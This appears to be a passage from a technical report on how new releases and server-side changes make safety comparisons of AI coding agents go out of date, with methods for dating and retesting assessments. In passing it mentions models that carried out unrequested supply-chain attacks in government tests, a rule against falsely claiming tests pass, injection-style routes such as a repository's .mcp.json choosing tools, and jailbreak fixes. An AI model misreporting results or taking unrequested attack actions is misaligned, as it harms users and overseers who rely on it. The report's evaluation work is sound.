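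Customers can learn more than the public. According to Soldani, Claude Code can export records of permission decisions, mode changes and plug-in loading. A company that collects these records can see how often its employees approve risky commands, which no outsider could learn even from the full source code. But the results describe only that company's configuration, and it may not want to publish them.

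None of these methods shows how a hosted agent works internally. A tester can run behavioural tests on it and set up a website to log what the agent sends, but can't tell from a failure whether the harness, the model or the server settings caused it.

### Access through regulators and embedded evaluators

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a way to examine proprietary models that doesn't depend on companies volunteering access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, and it may request access to source code for that evaluation.

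These powers apply to the model. The Act classes an agent such as Claude Code as an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. The Commission's AI Office can supervise a system when the same company developed both the system and its model, which would cover Claude Code and Codex but not an independent agent running on someone else's model. Even then, the Office supervises compliance with the Act's duties for that system, and a general coding assistant has few of them unless it falls into a high-risk category. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, including source code, so an inspection would help people choosing an agent only if officials published their findings.

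If a company voluntarily let an outside evaluator work inside it, the evaluator could in principle read the harness, the server settings and the records of real use together, which none of the other routes allows. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment.

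Whether that happens depends on the terms of access. The essay is about the pace of frontier AI development, so embedded evaluators may concentrate on new models and never examine the permission code of a product already on sale. AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra had this limit, since they don't show how well the checks in Codex would have contained the model. To compare agents, an evaluator would need access to the harness of a named release and permission to publish its findings, including unfavourable ones.

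## How new releases make a comparison out of date

A comparison describes the releases its author read, but people who install an agent afterwards normally get a newer release. That release might only fix a login error, or it might let the agent run a command that used to need the user's approval.

### Four releases a week

Claude Code, for example, is updated often. Barbaste and colleagues recorded its current version as 2.1.206 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026* (2026) confirms that versions 2.1.202 to 2.1.206 came out that week, and Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.206* (2026) dates the last of them to 9 July. Soldani checked his handbook against 2.1.241 on 23 August and against 2.1.322 on 12 November. Those versions may have come out earlier, but 2.1.322 was probably recent when he checked it, because Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) first recorded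 2.1.326 on 17 November.

The version number therefore rose by 116 in 18 weeks, or nearly one a day. There were probably fewer releases, because Anthropic seems to skip some numbers. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), an unofficial tally, counted 22 releases in the four weeks to 29 April, when the latest was 2.1.123. The number rose by 35 in almost the same period, from 2.1.88, the release that exposed the source code on 31 March. If Anthropic kept skipping numbers at that rate, the rise of 116 represents about 73 releases, or four a week.

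The 22 releases in April contained 564 changes, many of them unrelated to safety. The only change in 2.1.123, for example, fixed a login failure. Each release could make an assessment out of date, but the number of releases doesn't show whether any of them did.

New versions come out faster than research papers can be published. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Code finds the commit that introduced a bug. It appeared in October but used version 2.1.232, which is older than the version Soldani checked in August. The delay does little harm to a study of bug-finding, but it is a bigger problem for a safety comparison, which people use to decide what to install now.

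### The same agents in April and July

The best direct evidence of what releases change comes from Barbaste and colleagues, who compared their April snapshots of eight agents with the July releases. They were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenHands, Aider, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenClaw. The comparison can show changes in only seven of them, because the July entries for Claude Code still rely on the copy of its source from March.

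Over the quarter, Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe grew from 35,600 to 63,000. Aider, which volunteers now maintain, received only 18 commits. Some of the new Codex code, such as a voice interface, has little to do with protecting the user's machine. But OpenAI also added plug-ins from a marketplace and a mode in which the model writes code that calls its tools. Someone who confirmed in April that every path to an action passed through Codex's checks would need to confirm the same for the new paths.

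The study also reports that several features became more common between the two editions. Some of the increases came from changes in the agents, and others from adding Hermes, Pi and OpenCode to the sample in July.

| Feature | April | July | Reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only planning mode, among the four agents built by model providers | 2 | 4 | Two of the agents gained one |
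| Checkpoints that can restore the project's files to an earlier turn | 1 | 3 | Hermes and OpenCode joined the sample |
| Tools that stay out of the prompt until the model searches for them | 1 | 3 | Codex gained this, and Hermes joined the sample |
| A language model that reviews requests for approval | 1 | 2 | Codex's Guardian, which the April edition may have missed |

In a planning mode, the agent can read files but must get the user's approval for a plan before it changes anything. In April, a column for this feature would have shown a difference among the four provider-built agents. By July, all four would have had a "yes", so the column could no longer help anyone choose between them.

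Checkpoints are useful for safety because they let a user recover files the agent has damaged. The number of agents with checkpoints rose from one to three, but none of the original eight agents gained them. A reader who saw this as a trend might wrongly expect the next release of Codex or Gemini CLI to add checkpoints.

Other changes would not alter a yes/no table. Codex had a sandbox on Linux in both months, so its entry would still be "yes". But since mid-2026 Codex has included its own copy of Bubblewrap, the isolation program it now uses on Linux, and an older mechanism, Landlock, remains only as a fallback. An earlier review of the Landlock code would therefore cover a mechanism that most users no longer rely on.

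Mistral Vibe asks the user for permission in both editions, but it now keeps an "always allow" answer from one session to the next. A careless click can therefore matter for much longer than before, although the tool's entry in a column headed "asks before acting" would stay the same.

Repeating the April search on the July code can also give a wrong answer. Mistral renamed the setting that turns off permission questions from `auto_approve` to `bypass_tool_permissions`, so an assessor who searched for the old name could conclude that the setting no longer exists. OpenHands moved its agent loop, the code that runs the agent, from its main repository to a separate one, so an assessor who searched only the main repository would not find it.

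### Releases that changed a safety rule

Barbaste and colleagues reported in April that every system prompt that mentioned Git prohibited the agent from committing changes on its own initiative. By July this was no longer true. Mistral had removed the rule from Vibe's prompt, a change listed in its release notes as "Loosened the no-git-commit constraint". The new prompt includes instructions for committing and requires a line crediting Vibe as co-author. In Codex, the prompt for GPT-5.2 still contains the rule, but the prompt for GPT-5.6 does not contain the word "commit". The prompts for Claude Code (in the March copy), OpenCode and Hermes contain the rule.

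The April claim was also too strong when it was made. According to the July edition, the OpenHands prompt had never prohibited commits and had explained how to make them since before the study began.

These changes are a modest loosening. A commit on the user's own machine is usually easy to undo, and no prompt in the study allows the agent to push commits to a shared server without being asked. The rule was also only an instruction to the model, so deleting it removed no enforced limit. But a table column headed "commits only when asked" would have become wrong for Mistral Vibe within three months.

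The Codex commit rule is a doubtful example of the move from prompts into configuration that Barbaste and colleagues describe. According to one part of the study, a configuration switch replaced the rule. According to another, the switch controlled only how Codex credited commits and was no longer in use by July. If the second account is right, OpenAI dropped the rule without replacing it. A better example is Mistral Vibe's planning mode, which used to depend on the prompt. In July, the plan was the only file the agent could write to in that mode.

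Other releases made agents stricter. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release notes, reports that on 5 March Anthropic fixed a fault that had silently enabled every server listed in a project's `.mcp.json` file on first use. This file names outside tools for the agent to connect to, and it can come with a downloaded repository. Before the fix, whoever wrote the repository could therefore have chosen some of the agent's tools.

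Google tightened several of Gemini CLI's checks between April and July. For example, when the agent runs without a user present, it now loads a project's `.env` file only if the user has marked the folder as trusted.

Two July releases of Claude Code changed text that the model reads. Version 2.1.200 tightened the instructions for detecting attempts to send private data elsewhere, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026). A week later, Anthropic (2026) reported that notifications from background tasks now include an explicit statement that no human has responded. This is meant to stop the agent from acting on an approval that appears in the conversation but nobody gave. Unlike the `.mcp.json` fix, both changes depend on how well the model follows the text.

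More of these examples tighten protections than loosen them, so an old comparison may tend to understate how well an agent now protects its user. This evidence is weak, though, because companies have more reason to announce a new protection than the removal of one. The release notes can also be too vague to use. Releasebot's summary of version 2.1.326 mentions "stronger sandbox protections", but an assessor would need to know which actions the sandbox now blocks.

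### Why three observations needed revision

Three of the April edition's general observations needed substantial revision in July, but new releases were the main reason for only one of them.

The apparent rule that the largest agents have built-in sandboxes failed when Hermes and OpenCode, two large agents without them, joined the sample. The pattern still held in July among the original eight agents. Hermes was already public in April, so the rule may have been false when the study first stated it.

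The second observation was about features specific to one model provider, such as prompt caching, which saves money by reusing text the model has already processed. In April, the study inferred that agents supporting many providers would have to use only the features all of them share. That was too strong, because Hermes, Pi and OpenCode each support many providers and still use provider-specific features. Their developers do this by maintaining separate code for each provider. All three agents were new to the sample, although OpenHands had also improved its use of caching.

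The third observation no longer holds, mainly because an agent changed. It concerned the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard that lets a code editor control an agent. In April, the study found agents using such protocols only to connect with editors or with other companies' agents. By July, OpenHands could use ACP to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own loop. A user who does this may be relying on the permission checks in Codex instead of those in OpenHands, so one row for OpenHands in a safety table can no longer describe every way of running it.

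An assessor who reread the source code of the original eight agents every month would have noticed the change in OpenHands, but would have had to examine more agents to find the mistake about size and sandboxes.

### Inventories and structure

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that claims about inventory, such as tool counts, version numbers and individual entries in a feature table, "decay in weeks", while claims about structure have lasted so far. The structural claims cover how the agent loop works, which subsystems a harness has, and the absence of agent frameworks and of certain search methods.

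A developer can change a default by editing one line, but adding an operating-system sandbox takes thousands of lines and a lot of testing. A statement that an agent has a sandbox should therefore usually stay true longer than a statement that the sandbox is on by default.

One quarter is a short test, however. Suppose each agent changes some structural feature once every two years on average (an invented rate), and that changes are independent. The chance of seeing no change in seven agents over three months would be

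e<sup>−7 × 0.25 / 2</sup> ≈ 0.42

A quarter without changes would therefore be quite likely even if most of the agents changed within a few years. The evidence supports relying on a structural claim for a few months, but it can't show that the claim will stay true for years.

Sorting claims into the two groups is also easier after seeing which ones held up. In April, the study treated the link between size and sandboxing as structural, but that link lasted only until the next edition. A fairer test would be to label each claim in advance and count how many in each group had failed a year later.

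Even if the rule is right, it is of limited help to someone comparing agents for safety. The claims that lasted are about things like how the loop calls the model. Whether an agent runs a command without asking, or whether network access is off, is an entry in a feature table, and according to the study, such entries are likely to go out of date quickly.

### How quickly a column goes wrong

A small chance of change in each entry soon makes it unlikely that a whole column is still correct. If each of *n* entries has a probability *r* of changing in a month, and changes are independent, then after *t* months

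P(every entry is still correct) = (1 − *r*)<sup>*nt*</sup>

Suppose a column covers 11 agents, and each entry independently has a probability *r* of changing each month. If *r* is 5%, an invented figure, the probability that the whole column is still correct after three months is 0.95<sup>33</sup>, or about 18%. This calculation treats an entry as wrong for good once it has changed.

| Time since the assessment | One given entry is still correct | All 11 are still correct | Average number of wrong entries |
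|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 57% | 0.6 |
| 3 months | 86% | 18% | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 74% | 3% | 2.9 |

After three months, the entry for any one agent would probably still be correct, but picking the best of the 11 would be less reliable because one wrong entry can change which agent comes first.

The April-to-July comparison can't give a real value for *r*. Two of the four provider-built agents gained a planning mode in three months, a monthly rate of about 21% for that entry. None of the original eight gained checkpoints, so the rate for that entry is zero. Barbaste and colleagues also chose to discuss features that had changed, so averaging their examples would overestimate the rate.

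Changes in different agents are unlikely to be independent. Developers copy one another. OpenAI, for example, adopted Claude Code's names for hook events. Agents may also share a component. Claude Code's optional sandbox uses a package from Anthropic that Pi users can add as an extension, so a change to that package could affect both agents.

In the most extreme case of dependence, all 11 entries change together or not at all. The chance that the whole column is still correct after three months then rises from 18% to 86%, but in the other 14% of cases every entry is wrong. The average number of wrong entries is still 1.6.

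Entries for the same agent can also change together. When the OpenHands developers rebuilt their agent, they changed how it stores conversations, where its code is kept and which security analysers it includes. A rebuild like this can make most of an agent's row out of date while the rows for other agents remain correct. Agents also change at different rates. In one quarter, Aider received 18 commits while Codex gained half a million lines, so the Codex row is more likely to be out of date.

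### Snapshots from different dates

A comparison can be misleading even if every entry was correct on the day someone recorded it. Suppose an assessor counts how many of ten risky commands an agent refuses or asks about by default. The results for two invented agents are:

| Agent | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 7 |
| Agent B | 6 | 8 |

Agent B is ahead by one in both months. But if someone reads Agent A in July and takes Agent B's score from a table published in April, Agent A appears to lead by 7 to 6. If *S* is the score, the apparent difference is

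*S*<sub>A</sub>(July) − *S*<sub>B</sub>(April) = [*S*<sub>A</sub>(April) − *S*<sub>B</sub>(April)] + [*S*<sub>A</sub>(July) − *S*<sub>A</sub>(April)]

With these numbers, the sum is −1 + 2 = 1, where −1 is the real difference in April and 2 is Agent A's improvement since then. The ranking reverses whenever the agent with the newer snapshot has improved by more than the other agent's lead. Agents with similar scores are therefore the easiest to put in the wrong order, and readers need the comparison most for these agents.

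Comparisons often mix dates. The July tables by Barbaste and colleagues put Claude Code's code from March next to releases of other agents from July. Claude Code would look weaker than it was in July if Anthropic had added protections since March, and stronger if it had removed some. Copying the entries into a new table without the study's date label would hide the difference in dates.

A snapshot can also be newer than the program people use. Barbaste and colleagues read a development version of Aider from May 2026, but Aider's last stable release was in February. A protection added between those dates would appear in the study, but someone who installed the stable release in July would not have it.

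## Changes on the provider's servers that leave the code untouched

A server-side change, unlike a new release, can alter an agent without changing any file in its repository. Rereading the harness would not reveal the change, and the snapshot in the assessment would still match what users have installed.

Suppose a developer runs the same installed version of Codex on two consecutive days. On the second day, the harness may first download a new prompt from OpenAI. It then sends its context and a model identifier to OpenAI's servers, which pass the request to whichever model that identifier currently refers to. The hardware and software that run the model, and any safety filter that checks the request or the reply, may also have changed since the day before. When a tool call comes back, the harness applies the same permission check and sandbox as before. So *h* is identical on both days,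 but *s* and *m* may differ.

A limit enforced on the user's machine still applies after these server-side changes, unless the downloaded settings can switch it off. The code shows which settings the harness accepts from a server, so a reader can work out how much the provider could change through them, though not what it will send next month.

### Prompts and settings that arrive as data

The prompts that Codex downloads come in a catalogue with an entry for each model. In July 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues, the catalogue covered models from GPT-5.2 to the GPT-5.6 family. It also sets how much the model reasons and which kinds of tools it gets, so OpenAI can retune the agent for a new model without users installing an update. One reasoning level, `ultra`, makes the agent hand parts of a task to subagents automatically, so a change to these entries could affect what the agent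 does as well as how much it reasons.

The repository also contains old prompt templates that the code no longer uses, which a reader could mistake for the current ones. To know what the model receives on a given day, someone has to run Codex and keep a dated copy of what it downloads.

Codex can also have its conversation history summarised on OpenAI's servers instead of on the user's machine. AISI's experiments with Mythos 5 showed that a prohibition in a summary can greatly reduce harmful actions. If OpenAI changed how its servers summarise, the agent could lose such a prohibition halfway through a long task, and the public code would not show why.

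Two users of the same version of Mistral Vibe can receive different prompts on the same day. The prompts are text files, and GrowthBook, a service for running experiments and feature switches, selects which variant each user gets. Mistral has used such server-side experiments to test a prompt that ranks instructions in seven levels, from critical rules down to text from outside sources, which the model should treat only as data.

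A tester with one account may see only one of the variants. Suppose the agent takes an unsafe action in 5% of tasks under the prompt that 90% of users get, and in 20% under the prompt that the other 10% get (invented figures). The average rate is 6.5%, but most testers would measure about 5% and have no reason to suspect that the other prompt exists.

The March copy of Claude Code has a similar split, but it depends on the build rather than a server. At first, Anthropic included some parts of the system prompt only in its internal builds, such as a rule against claiming that all tests pass when the output shows failures. A reader who found that rule in the source could wrongly conclude that ordinary users had it too.

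### A different model, or the same model served differently

A provider can replace the model behind a name while requests to that name continue to work. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a review of six companies' public documents, describes a recent case. From 8 October 2026, Google answered requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which had been available for eight weeks, with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the redirect in its changelog, but the model's replies did not mention it, so a developer whose program used the old name would have needed to read the changelog to learn that a different model was answering.

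The provider can also keep the model's weights the same but change how it runs them. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Changes like this can make agents safer. If somebody discovers a new jailbreak, a provider can block it for all users at once, including those who never update their harness.

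Some server-side changes are mistakes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4. According to the paper's summary, routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and a separate fault put stray characters into the model's output. Neither the customers' software nor the interface it used to reach the model had changed.

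An error rate like this matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent makes many calls per task. If each call had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, a ten-call task would have about an 83% chance of including at least one misrouted call (1 − 0.84<sup>10</sup>). If the servers kept each session in one place, however, some users would have had every call misrouted and others none. The 16% is also a maximum, so the usual rate was probably lower, and a misrouted call can still get a good answer.

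On three occasions in 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with improperly modified server-side system prompts. None of these modifications required a change to the app on users' phones. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two of the incidents on employees acting without permission and one on a faulty update.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that a hosted model can change substantially under the same product name. It compared the responses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the same tasks in March and June 2023 and found large differences, including in mathematics and in answers to sensitive questions. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. Extra text around a correct program can also stop it from running, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 had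 become worse at programming.

Chen's team found this drop by comparing two versions that OpenAI had explicitly identified as different, so Chishti and colleagues' description of it as happening without any version change is misleading. The experiment shows how much can change when a provider moves customers from one version to the next, but it doesn't show that a fixed version changed.

Chishti and colleagues also ran a small test on Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five attempts at each. Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every check one day and failed one check the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. This is weak evidence, because a model that samples its output can produce different code on two days even when nothing has changed. Telling a real change from this ordinary variation requires many more samples or a more informative measurement.

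### Detecting a change from a single token

A cheaper and more sensitive test uses the probabilities that a model computes for the next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. A token with a 50% chance, for example, has a log probability of about −0.69. A change on the server may shift these numbers even when the chosen token stays the same.

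Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built their test on this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities that come with it. Repeating an identical request gives slightly different numbers, because the provider processes requests in changing batches and on different machines. The test therefore compares averages from two periods:

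*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the average log probability of token *i* in the first period, *b*<sub>i</sub> is its average in the second, and *n* is the number of different tokens seen. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in one period and −0.7, −1.0 and −3.3 in the next, the differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and *S* is about 0.23.

To find out whether 0.23 is more than ordinary variation, the test mixes the samples from both periods, then many times over splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *S*. If random splits rarely produce a value as large as 0.23, the model or the way it is served has probably changed.

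The team compared this method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The alterations ranged from a single step of extra training to the removal of most of a model's weights. One rival method compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares the text of longer answers to 25 prompts. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating changed models from unchanged ones.

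| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The difference in cost is more certain than the difference in accuracy, since the intervals for the first two methods overlap. But the new method was much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the removal of about one in sixteen and Model Equality Testing required half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute and changes the weights very little.

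At this price, the team could monitor 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million responses and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Monitoring time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, so the average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing within three months of an assessment.

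OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 years of monitoring, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate. Those seven mostly serve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An agent that uses a commercial model served by the model's developer may therefore be subject to fewer changes than average, although three changes are too few to give a reliable rate.

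Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The team deliberately set a strict threshold, counting a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed smaller ones. They also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

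A positive result shows that something changed, but not whether the agent became safer, more dangerous or neither. In one case at the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. A new safety filter and an accidental loss of safety training could both produce a positive result, and telling them apart would require a behavioural test.

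The method also misses changes that matter for agents. It sends the letter "x" without the agent's system prompt, so it would not detect a change if OpenAI rewrote the prompt in Codex's catalogue. It would also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes long answers end sooner. The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities, which was true of 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made the one-token version of the test impossible there.

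### Four audited models, one year later

Log probabilities show how often hosted models change, but not how much the changes affect decisions. Facchini repeated one experiment over 13 months, making 248,400 calls in total. Each model played a venture capital investor who read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the founder's name, which suggested a gender and an origin. One full run used 216 profiles, each repeated 25 times.

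This study of bias in investment decisions did not test agents; the models answered a single prompt and had no tools. It is still relevant to agents because a harness calls its model through the same kind of identifier and depends on the same providers.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By September 2026, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used to reach it. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier.

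GPT-4.1 still offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The 0.30 advantage that founders with French names had over those with White American names in 2025 disappeared. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years. A third run five weeks later gave a university effect of 0.38, which suggests that the drop was more than variation between runs.

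The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is stronger than the evidence for the drop in the university effect. Tested together, the nine effects in the study differed between the two years (p = 0.005). The drop is statistically significant if each call is treated as a separate observation. But the calls used only 36 names, and the drop is no longer significant in a stricter analysis that accounts for the repeated names. The 2025 responses also contain no record of which model produced them, so Facchini relies on the program that sent the requests as evidence that it was GPT-4.1.

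Facchini uses "version drift" more narrowly than this report does. In the study, it means that the provider serves the same model in a different way, while "product drift" means that the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. This report treats both as server-side changes, which are only one kind of version drift. The distinction is useful for describing what a provider did, but an outsider often can't apply it. For example, the GPT-4.1 results don't show whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or quietly replaced it.

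All the models in the study, old and new, favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares this bias, although an audit's figures apply only to one model on one date. A general finding about the safety of a provider's models may not carry over to later models in the same way. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds, and it concerns a bias that every model happened to share. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 never carried out a full supply-chain attack that it had not been asked for, but its successors did.

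A replacement model can also show the same tendency in a different form. When the older DeepSeek model decided to invest, it gave elite founders about €30,000 more than others. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but elite founders' lead in funding rates grew from 7 percentage points to 33. A safety test that measures only one kind of harmful action could make such a shift look like an improvement. For example, an agent's new model might delete fewer files but send more private data to outside servers.

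### How much notice providers give

Providers normally announce when they will retire a model, which gives customers some time to test the replacement. Facchini compared the minimum notice in each provider's documentation with what happened to the models in the study.

| Provider | Stated minimum notice for generally available models | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
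| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None of its models in the study was due to retire |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date is documented for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the two cases where the notice given could be compared with a stated period, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but OpenAI did not say either reason applied to GPT-4.1. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model or notice before a particular model changes. Anthropic's 60-day notice period is in its documentation but not its commercial terms, so Anthropic could change it by editing a web page. Facchini read only public documents, and large customers may have negotiated better terms.

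These periods apply to retirements. They don't require a provider to announce a new safety filter, a change of hardware or a revised prompt, so a customer who reads every retirement notice could still miss most of the changes described above.

### What dated model identifiers fix

The usual safeguard is to request a model by a dated identifier, such as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, instead of a general name that the provider redirects to newer models. This is good practice because it keeps ordinary upgrades from reaching the agent until someone chooses them, and it lets two testers who work months apart request the same model. If they use a general name, they may not know that they tested different models. Four of the six companies in Facchini's review document general names of this kind, and Mistral warns that people who use them may be affected by changes without notice.

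The monitoring data give some support for relying on dated identifiers. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed, including the dated `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Over the same months they detected a change in GPT-4o as served by Azure, so the company that hosts a model can matter as much as the model's name. The OpenAI endpoints were monitored for a combined 6.9 years, and if changes occur at random, finding none is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

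A dated identifier fixes only what the provider promises to keep unchanged, which is usually the model's weights at most. According to Facchini, Anthropic makes the firmest commitment of the four providers that offer fixed versions, but even Anthropic excludes its infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. The filters are especially important for agents. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. The same model might have completed far fewer attacks with them on, and its name could be the same in both cases.

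Facchini's study used a dated GPT-4.1 identifier, and the model's results still changed. Claude Fable 5.1 changed even faster, with its preference for elite universities rising from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the model name returned with each response stayed the same. Facchini can't rule out that this was noise, since each model had only one repeat run. But the first 5 repetitions of the October run took 48 minutes and the remaining 20 took 18 minutes, so the way Anthropic served the model may have changed during the test.

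For an agent, the model identifier also leaves out everything in *s*. A user who fixes the model in Codex still receives whatever prompt the catalogue currently lists for it. In Gemini CLI, one model name may not describe even a single session, because the harness includes a router that chooses a Gemini model for each request. Repeating a test therefore requires recording the prompt and the settings as well as the identifier.

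Dated identifiers also expire. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot on 14 January 2027, 21 months after its release. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat a test of it, even if the original testers recorded the exact name.

A company can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. The weights, serving software and filters then change only when the company changes them. Open weights don't help if someone else serves the model, since 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in open-weight models. Running a model privately is practical with OpenHands or Aider, which work with many models, but harder with Claude Code, which Anthropic built around its own features. The company would also have to make its own fixes when someone finds a new jailbreak.

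## How to date, test and renew a source-based assessment

An assessor can make it easy to tell whether an assessment still applies after a new release or server-side change. To do this, the assessor has to record exactly what was examined, claim no more than the evidence supports, test what the code alone can't establish, and list the events that should prompt a reassessment.

### The assessment record

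The record should cover all five components that determine an agent's behaviour. If one is missing, a later tester who gets a different result can't tell whether the agent or the test changed. Kondo and colleagues, who used Claude Code to find the origins of bugs, described their set-up in enough detail to serve as an example.

| Component | What to record | What Kondo and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
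| Harness, *h* | Release or commit | Claude Code 2.1.232 |
| Model, *m* | Identifier and reasoning settings | Claude Sonnet 5, high effort |
| Server settings, *s* | A copy of what the model received | Full requests and responses, saved by a proxy |
| Configuration, *u* | Permission mode, tools, memory | Mode `dontAsk`, shell tool only, user settings and automatic memory off |
| Environment, *e* | Files, operating system, network | A read-only repository, no network access |
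| Test limits | Time, cost and number of runs | 600 seconds and $5 per attempt, three runs per case |

The proxy is especially useful because it saves everything that passes between the harness and the provider, including any prompt that arrived from a server. The team ran each case three times because Claude Code gave them no way to control the randomness of the model's output.

For an open-source agent, the assessor should record the commit, not just the version number. The record should also give the date of each reading and test, and the file and line supporting each structural claim, as Rombaut did.

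Using one harness version throughout a comparison also makes the results easier to interpret. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web applications, ran five GPT models on Codex 0.144.6, so the differences in their results can't be due to a new Codex release. But Codex downloads a separate prompt for each model, so a complete record would include those prompts too.

### Matching the words to the evidence

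Suppose a comparison says of Tern, an invented coding agent:

> Tern is safe because it runs in a sandbox and never deletes your work.

A version that the evidence could support might be:

> On Linux with default settings, the sandbox in Tern 3.4.1 (commit 7c1e9a4) blocked all 40 shell commands that tried to write outside the project folder. Using the model `example-large-2026-09-01`, Tern deleted no uncommitted work in 300 runs of a published set of repair tasks, so its average deletion rate on those tasks was probably below 1%. Both tests took place on 2 November 2026.

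The corrected version drops "safe", which no single test could establish, and replaces "never" with a count and an upper limit. It names the model only for the second claim, because the sandbox should block the same writes whichever model Tern uses. It leaves out macOS because nobody tested Tern there. It uses the past tense so that it will still be true after Tern changes.

### Testing what the code leaves open

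The 40 writes test the harness. The tester can use a substitute model server that returns prepared tool calls, as described earlier for closed programs. This method works equally well on open programs and costs almost nothing, because it doesn't use a real model. It can also reveal mistakes in the assessor's reading of the code.

Whether Tern deletes uncommitted work inside the project depends on the model, so the tester has to run the whole agent many times. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

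*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 runs, this gives a bound of 0.99%. For 30 runs the bound is 9.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

A 1% failure rate may still be too high. A developer who gave such an agent one task on each of 250 working days would have about a 92% chance of losing work at least once in the year. The 300 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate just below 1%.

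The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, they are strong evidence about those 30 tasks but much weaker evidence about others. In the extreme case, where each task always has the same outcome, the repeats add nothing and the bound for similar tasks is the 9.5% that 30 runs would give. Adding new tasks therefore supports a claim about a wide range of work better than repeating old ones.

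### Events that end a claim's validity

Git can list every line that differs between two commits, and an assessor can use that list to decide what to test again.

| What changed between releases | What to do |
|---|---|
| Permission checks, the sandbox, hooks, or the code that loads their settings | Read the new code and repeat every test |
| A new tool or a new way to load extensions | Trace the new route through the checks, then test it |
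| Prompts, tool descriptions, history summaries or the default model | Repeat the behavioural tests |
| An outside library that enforces isolation | Repeat every test |
| Colours, layout or translations | Nothing, unless the approval prompt changed |

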